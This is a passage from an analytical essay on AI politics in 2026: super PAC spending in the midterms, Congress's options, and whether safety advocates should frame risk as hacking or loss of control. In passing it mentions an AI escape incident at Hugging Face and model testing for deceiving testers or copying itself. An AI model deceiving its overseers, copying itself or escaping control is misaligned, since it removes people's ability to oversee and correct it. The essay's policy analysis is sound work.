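| Supported candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

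Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported plenty of candidates in safe seats. For example, if 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win, 41 victories would mean it won only one of eight close races. The effect of its money is easier to judge in a few contests where both sides spent heavily or the result was in doubt.

The best-known race is the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost it after the industry group Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and the safety group Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The industry side claimed the victory, but the safety side had spent almost twice as much, so the race shows that neither side could win the seat by spending alone, not that industry money is more effective.

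Leading the Future's win also had drawbacks for the group. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after a backlash from OpenAI's employees. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

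The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, which the Republican Darline Graham lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two pro-industry committees had spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which credits TechCrunch. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). AI money evidently wasn't enough for her to win in a bad year for Republicans, but we can't tell whether it hurt her chances.

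*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the two industries together and finds that they lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the day after the election. Crypto's largest super PAC alone spent $166 million of the $250 million, so the count is better evidence about crypto's influence than about AI's.

Pro-safety groups had mixed results too. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, but several Republicans it supported lost. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million opposing the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, who both lost. Flint's race was a rare direct test in a general election because Leading the Future's Republican arm had supported him, though the national swing again helped the winner.

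A candidate who wins with a group's help may not support the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

Money can still do a lot to stop a bill, since opponents of a federal law need to win over only one chamber or the president. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October and intends to spend again in 2028. A legislator who remembers what happened to Bores may decide that an AI safety bill isn't worth the trouble. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. That seems likelier for data centres, where voters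 have voted people out of office, than for safety audits.

### What can the next Congress do?

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This is enough to pass a bill in the House but far short of what they need to override a Trump veto.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
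|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate on most bills in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers are based on every Democrat voting the same way, which is unlikely. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the main elements of an AI law, or on whether it should override state laws. They also disagree about who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

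John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, may matter more than any outside campaign. He has been revising a 2023 AI safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz. If Thune supported the result, four Republican votes would be easy to find. Drafts would reportedly make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause. That duty is demanding and may not make it into the final bill.

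Data-centre legislation has a better chance of passing. On 9 November, six days after the election, the existing Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of serving data centres. That was more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto, though senators who agree to debate a bill may still oppose the final version.

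Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the framework that the White House sent Congress in March. It covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Trump would be more likely to sign such a bill, but those subjects have little to do with losing control of AI. At the other extreme, a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably need a veto-proof majority, and its Democratic supporters haven't yet shown that they can unite their own party behind it.

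Democrats have more leverage when Trump wants something from them. He wants a single federal rulebook, and Congress can't pass one without Democratic votes. They could offer to override some state laws in return for incident reports or outside audits, although many of them would consider that a bad deal. They could also attach safety measures to a spending or defence bill that Trump needs. If he vetoed it, he would lose the rest of the bill too, but he would have little reason to accept a clause that his allies in the industry strongly opposed.

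From January, Democratic committee chairs can investigate without his signature, calling AI executives to testify and demanding documents about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas executives will receive. Hearings can't make a company test a model or pause its training, but they can reveal facts that California's disclosure law left private. They can also keep an incident in the news until legislators agree on a remedy.

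Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago, partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress. That pressure will probably increase, because Democrats flipped six governorships, giving them 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Those states can pass AI laws without Trump's approval, unless Congress agrees to stop them.

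## Should advocates argue from hackers or from loss of control?

Advocates who meet the new members of Congress in January will have to decide which danger to talk about. Some would start with hackers, terrorists and foreign spies. Officials already act on those threats, and an early success leaves behind staff, money and legal powers that later measures can use. Others think advocates should talk openly about losing control of AI, because a government won't protect people from a danger nobody has told it about.

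Both groups can cite Executive Order 14409, which followed Mythos Preview by only about two months but has models tested only for hacking ability.

Whittlestone wants advocates to make both arguments. She argues that a government that prepares for AI-assisted attacks on its infrastructure also gets better at noticing early signs of more extreme threats. She wants other people to keep making the case for AI safety itself, and doubts that any single organisation could do all of this work.

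### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025, days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the interior ministry.

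The British institute kept working on loss of control under its new name, and launched the Alignment Project five months later.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to study the dangers of AI, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers but also had to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

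Both governments dropped the word "safety", so the renaming can't be why the results differed. British ministers still wanted research on control, while the Trump administration mainly wanted to help American companies compete. The American institute survived a change of president, though we can't tell whether it would have under its old name.

### The case for naming the danger

The fullest argument for talking about loss of control is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He describes four stages that a policymaker has to pass through:

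- **Level 0:** knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** is convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
- **Level 2:** actively pushes for measures to prevent it.
- **Level 3:** keeps pushing even when it is costly or nobody else will.

He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached Level 0. In the US Congress, 39 members (21 Democrats and 18 Republicans), or about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He puts roughly three members at Level 3.

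Segerie says the number has doubled about every 5.5 months, up from "a handful" in early 2023. It can't have doubled that fast for the whole period. If the handful was five, that rate would have produced more than 700 members by mid-2026, but Congress has only 535. Growth from five to about 40 in some 40 months is three doublings, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe only recent growth. The count predates the news about the attack on Hugging Face, so it is probably too low now.

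CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one contained the word "takeover".

A minority of submissions raised loss of control, but more did so than a search for exact words would find. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, for example, lists loss of control beside accidents and malicious use, but a search for "takeover" would miss it. A reader of Segerie's essay had an AI model check every submission, and it found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie conceded that his search term was too narrow. He then had another model read the 64 submissions that CeSIA's tool had flagged as discussing AI with its own goals, and counted about nine that mentioned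 extinction or human disempowerment.

Segerie attributes much of the silence to self-censorship. He describes a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its writers feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission.

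However, some organisations stay silent because they disagree. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Bryson (2026) asks for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and wants the UN to treat AI as a product whose makers are liable for it. CCG and GNI (2026), two digital rights groups, want the UN to look beyond "frontier risks" such as nuclear and biological security and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy.

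Governments show a similar pattern. According to Segerie, the main AI risk discussed at the last G7 meeting was child safety. He welcomes the inclusion of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the ministers' declaration, but it left out loss of control. Officials evidently write down threats they already accept as real. We can't tell whether the text would have changed if more advocates had talked about loss of control.

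Segerie's best argument is that the success of persuading officials with hacking can be limited and short-lived. Mythos Preview helped him talk to ministers' staff about hacking, but they went no further than that. He also thinks a recommendation is easily abandoned if the officials who adopted it never understood the reason for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

One reader who has worked around Washington politics disagreed. He had persuaded someone in politics to worry about a terrorist group using AI to make a virus, but couldn't name anyone persuaded by the argument from superintelligence. He wrote that nuclear war and a deadlier Covid are already real to legislators, and that the experts who draft a law will probably include the other dangers anyway. He was unsure about this last point, and the record is mixed. California's SB 53 lists loss of control among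 the risks that developers must plan for, but the officials who wrote Trump's order didn't add it.

### ControlAI's direct campaign

ControlAI tells legislators plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour devised its "Direct Institutional Plan", in which campaigners contact lawmakers and ask them to take a public position. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says most lawmakers have never heard of the danger. He thinks the problem is this lack of information, and that policy organisations worry too much about persuasion and respectability.

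The campaign has had results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that a team of three persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. One campaigner was behind the Canadian statement and hearings. That is impressive for so few people, and it counts against the view that legislators will avoid anyone who mentions extinction.

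But legislators risk very little by signing, and neither country has passed a law as a result. There was also no comparison group, and legislators might have signed just as readily if ControlAI had made an argument about hackers instead.

Segerie admires the campaign but thinks convincing people takes much longer than informing them. He cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. A single meeting with a minister's adviser probably achieves no more, so he wants several independent groups to repeat the same message. Industry already has this advantage. He cites a Corporate Europe Observatory count in which 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

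### What do experiments show?

Reading about an AI catastrophe makes people more worried about one. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about it, and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that the present harms still worried people more. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in three countries each read one story about an AI disaster, and every story increased its readers' concern.

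Getting people to act is harder. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to do something about each. On an index where harm to the environment scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index ranks the harms, but doesn't show how many more people would write to a legislator after reading about one instead of another.

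In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk was the weakest, while messages about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They worked with the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, and Blue State, a campaign agency. Both organizations benefit from knowing which messages work, but they also have an interest in showing that messaging matters.

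In a Social Change Lab trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, according to a policy advocate who commented on Segerie's essay. The commenter guesses that people need to see how a catastrophe could happen. If so, an argument about human attackers could prepare an audience for one about loss of control. The trial also found that anger predicted willingness to act, while anxiety did not.

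The attack on Hugging Face may work in a similar way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals rated messages as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants had not heard about. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, and they don't report how many people took part or how far opinions moved, so this is suggestive at best.

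Few studies measure support for actual policies. In a US experiment by Brodeur with 2,142 participants, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation by about the same amount whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. In the first round of the Engagious groups, participants supported six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, including compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter limits on chip exports.

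These studies all tested arguments on members of the public, not on legislators, who have to weigh lobbyists, party leaders and their next election. The message that brings the most people to a protest could be the wrong one for a private meeting with a senator.

### Do radical demands backfire?

Advocates can mention loss of control without demanding a radical remedy for it, though people often treat the two as one decision. Advocates of bold demands sometimes appeal to the Overton window, reasoning that a law on audits will look moderate if someone asks for a complete halt to AI development.

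Some people who work on AI policy think the window metaphor misleads, because an extreme demand can make its supporters, and everything else they propose, look unreasonable to officials who have little time to judge each idea separately. They often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre and which opponents of regulation still bring up. These critics prefer a ratchet, in which each small success is hard to undo and makes the next demand smaller. Their example was President Biden's executive order, which made developers report on their largest models. A later law would only have had to expand the office that received the reports.

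Trump revoked that order, so this ratchet did not hold, though a statute such as SB 53 may hold better.

Other advocates reply that Congress now passes few bills, many of them very large, which leaves little room for a series of small steps. One advocate asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who were badly informed or didn't know whose approval a proposal needed. None complained about radical ideas, though officials may be too polite to say this to a visitor. Industry can also call almost any rule extreme. Companies fought SB 1047 even though it was much milder than a pause.

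Neither side offers systematic evidence, but both agree that some blunt warnings helped, including the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories named the danger without demanding a particular law. The risk of backfiring therefore seems to come more from the remedy advocates demand than from the danger they describe.

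### Leicht's criticism of safety advocacy

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, Leicht argues that the methods that worked in 2023 no longer work. Politicians then knew they didn't understand AI, and safety advocates were often the first experts to brief them. His main example is Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and a quick search would show them which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

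Leicht thinks the movement also lacks political leverage. Voters approve of safety rules but rank other issues higher. Republicans associate the cause with Democrats, who had done little to defend it. Its proposals are also too costly to pass quietly with votes from both parties.

He is sceptical of simply talking about security instead. Officials will notice if someone who campaigned for AI safety last year returns as an AI security expert with the same demands. He thinks the new name can succeed only if the movement gives up some of its old demands, and he sees little discussion of which ones.

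The near-collapse of Trump's order in May 2026 supports Leicht, since an insider linked the order with "doomers" even though it focused on hackers. But Trump eventually signed a slightly weaker version, so the suspicion didn't stop it. The British institute also fits Leicht's advice, since it dropped its work on bias and kept its work on control.

One of Leicht's readers replied that security is more than a new label for safety. Safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to us, which governments care about more. On this view, an AI system that escapes control is a threat to the state, so advocates could present loss of control as a security problem. Another reader cited a discouraging precedent from the 1950s, when scientists who opposed nuclear tests had to accept nuclear deterrence before officials would listen, and lost their standing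 as neutral experts once equally qualified scientists contradicted them.

Leicht also warned against "poisoned" wins, such as state laws and alliances with opponents of data centres. He feared the public would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause. So far this looks too pessimistic, since SB 53 became a model for other states and opposition to data centres helped candidates in November. But he was right that the state laws would do little to restrain the largest developers.

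### When does the argument change the measure?

The choice of which danger to describe makes no difference for measures that block something every attacker needs. Repairing a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, stops both criminals and AI agents from exploiting it. For other measures, the advocate's argument affects what the drafters write.

| Measure | Argued from human attackers | Argued from loss of control |
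|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Find and fix flaws | The same |
| DNA screening | Check orders and customers | The same |
| Guarding model weights | Keep out thieves and dishonest staff | Also restrict the company's own AI agents |
| Testing models | See whether a model can help with an attack | Also see whether it deceives testers or tries to copy itself, and test it before staff use it |
| Incident reports | Report break-ins and damage | Also report unauthorised actions that hurt nobody |
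| Shutdown duty | Little reason for one | Be able to turn off every copy |
| Limits on development | Hard to justify | The main justification |

In the first two cases, advocates lose little by talking only about hackers. In the next three, a bill can pass with a title that covers both dangers but wording that covers only one. For example, SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident left out the attack on Hugging Face. An advocate who had described an escape that injured nobody would have had a reason to object to that definition.

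The Engagious groups suggest that advocates can win support for a shutdown duty without convincing people that a catastrophe is coming. They may still need a few legislators who believe in the danger to defend the clause when a company asks for its removal. A limit on development needs many more believers, because fear of hackers gives a legislator hardly any reason to vote for it.
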